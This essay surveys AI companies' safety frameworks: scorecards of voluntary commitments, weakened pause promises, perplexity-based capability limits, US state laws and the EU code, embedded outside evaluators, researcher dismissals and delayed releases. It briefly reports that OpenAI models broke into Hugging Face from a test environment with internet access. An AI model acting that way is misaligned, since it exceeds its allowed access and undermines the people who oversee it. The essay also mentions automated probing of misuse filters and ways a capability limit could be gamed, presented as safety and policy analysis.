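No law requires interpretability, but several now cover the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe their tests and safeguards. These frameworks grew out of voluntary promises to governments, so several years of evidence show how companies treat promises that nobody can enforce.

### Three scorecards

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find faults. A company scored a point on a question if the researchers found a document, published by the company before the end of 2024, showing that the answer was yes.

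At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of them for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers more than promises. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grades run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

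| Scorecard | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI, 83% | 53% (average) | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic, 34% | 18% (median) | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Anthropic, 2.66 | 0.88 (median) | Mistral, 0.33 |

In the July index, OpenAI came second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

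Low scores can have innocent explanations. The White House signatories scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to publish how, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the signatories hardly develop models. Nobody monitored the commitments, so outsiders can't tell which zeros were real failures.

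SaferAI's scores depend on a demanding standard that its own staff helped to write, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion. On governance, which covers things like who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. A typical company could therefore improve a great deal by making promises that at least one rival has already made.

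The July grades are partly a matter of opinion. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts are known for their concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The two ratings of safety frameworks also don't independently confirm each other, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

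All three scorecards rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. Its evidence ended on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Even the most careful reader of the frameworks could not have learned from them that a test environment had internet access, or that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors. A score based on documents can show that a promise is missing or vague, but it is poor evidence that a company keeps its promises.

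### The promise to pause

The index reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed, developers agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. The institute's summaries of the current frameworks show how much more room they leave:

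| Company | What the current framework allows | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may justify going ahead partly by the "competitive landscape", including how its safeguards compare with rivals' | The board and a separate trust must approve if that comparison plays a major role |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards because of what rivals have released | A board committee "may reverse a decision" |
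| Google DeepMind | It may release a model once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable | Nobody named |
| Meta | Its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk may approve a model or ask for more tests or safeguards | The board has oversight, but its power over releases is unclear |

OpenAI attaches three conditions to its adjustment. The overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than its rivals'.

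Competition is the main reason the companies give. A company that pauses alone may lose the market to a rival, as in the earlier example of two companies and three months of safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that stopping would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also thinks companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

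Promises that depend on what rivals do could fail when people most need them. Suppose four companies each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. If one company does so, the other three can lower their safeguards to its level. Each can say, perhaps correctly, that its own release adds little risk because the dangerous help is already available.

An unconditional promise is also worth little if a company would break it under pressure, and admitting this in advance may be more honest. But the reviewers called the changes "moving goalposts", and one said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

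Anthropic has replaced some firm commitments with public goals that have target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build a system that finds ways around the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for doing so. Such goals can lead to useful work, but meeting them is not a condition for releasing a model.

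### A limit for everyone

If fear of rivals keeps companies from pausing, one remedy is a limit that applies to all of them. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

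To enforce such a limit, companies need a way to measure capability. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. Testers give the model a real passage and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then calculate:

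```
log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)
```

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 105 for both. One company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 150:

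```
105 / 130 = 0.81
105 / 150 = 0.70
```

Only the second model would reach Pachocki's range, although the two predict the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised a more serious problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. This can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

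Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so this objection may not defeat his proposal. Even with a good measure, an agreement between rivals would also need checks and penalties. In July, the Future of Life Institute complained that earlier calls for a pause left out what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. It also noted that no company had committed to going first.

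### What the laws require

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act also covers these models, and signing its code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies. The table uses the institute's summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) for the reporting deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) for the audits.

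| Rule | What companies must publish or report | What they must do about safety | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 15 days | Follow their own framework | No yearly audit |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | Follow their own framework | No yearly audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework | Follow their own framework | Every year from 2028 |
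| EU code of practice | A framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office | Set measurable risk limits and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Where appropriate |

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They require companies to describe how they test for such risks and how they review their safeguards before a release. But they mainly require companies to publish a plan and follow it. None of the provisions in the table sets a maximum risk above which a company may not release a model.

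A company's duty therefore depends on how it words its own framework. A company that promises to stop at a particular test score could break the law by continuing, but one that promises only to "consider" stopping can comply by discussing it. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of language in most frameworks, and they note that it is still legally unclear what would violate SB 53. Such a law may encourage companies to make vague promises, because those are harder to break.

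The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine.

Anthropic now keeps two separate documents. Its *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers legal duties and uses thresholds like those in the state laws, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers voluntary measures against the most extreme risks, such as threats to human survival. This separation makes it easier to weaken a voluntary promise without affecting legal compliance.

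The Illinois audits will check whether a company has followed the law's requirements. They could reveal that a company skipped a promised test, which a reader of its framework would not notice. But a developer could pass the audit and still have a dangerous model. The developer also hires the auditor, so the conflict of interest seen under the Common Criteria could recur.

The EU code comes closest to a duty to be safe. Companies that sign it agree to base decisions about developing and releasing models on whether the risks are acceptable, and to explain why their risk limits ensure safety. They choose those limits themselves, so the code's effect depends largely on whether the AI Office rejects weak ones.

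### Reviewers inside the companies

Laws and scorecards reveal little about what happens inside a company between publications, so some evaluators now work there. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also have evaluators at Anthropic.

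OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

Both companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone attack their systems. But a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a security flaw or an embarrassing finding. Delays could matter even more, since a warning published after a launch can't affect the decision to launch. Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger as written, because they give METR broad access and allow only narrow redactions. The arrangements are too new to show how either company will respond to a damaging report.

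These reviewers could fill a gap that the index found in earlier outside testing. OpenAI told the institute that it finished external testing of its flagship model only "after some period of broad internal use", when staff had already faced many of the risks that the tests were meant to find. Evaluators who work inside the company could start much earlier. But neither company has said that its reviewers can stop a model from being used, so their influence depends on persuading managers or the public.

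### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need staff who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement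 about safety.

Outsiders can't judge whose account is right without seeing the messages and the rules OpenAI applied to them. A company can reasonably punish staff for leaking secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees who don't know what they may tell that evaluator are safest saying little, even if OpenAI's account is correct. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may share.

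California's law bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, and it requires companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But METR is a private nonprofit, so an employee who speaks to its staff may not have the same protection.

### What has actually held back a model

More companies are publishing safety plans as legal deadlines approach. The institute found that five of the nine companies had published frameworks and updated them, which fits the prediction that companies would publish more documents under new laws. It is harder to tell whether anyone can now make a company delay a release.

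The newest voluntary agreement doesn't give anyone that power. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The 2023 commitments had no way to check compliance either. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

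The clearest case of outside force came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, an older kind of law, to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 days after its release. The institute mentions similar restrictions on an OpenAI model afterwards. The government can therefore stop a release, but it acted for national security reasons, not because a company had failed to meet a published safety standard.

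The best evidence that companies' own checks can be binding came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its newest models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. Johnson reports that the delay will last six weeks and could be extended in January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a model while it strengthened monitoring, and it plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before using new models to train later ones.

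This is the second piece of evidence against the prediction that no company would delay a launch by months unless a government insisted. The first was Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April. It also shows that a company can weaken its written promise to pause and still pause in practice. Anthropic may hope to gain from the delay, since Amodei wants rivals to copy its safety practices and lawmakers to require them. But it accepted a commercial cost before either had happened.

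Amodei has suggested that Congress let a federal centre decide when training should be paused. For now, Anthropic's managers will decide in January whether the filters are good enough. METR can criticise their decision and the Commerce Department might block a release, but the state laws don't require prior approval from either of them.
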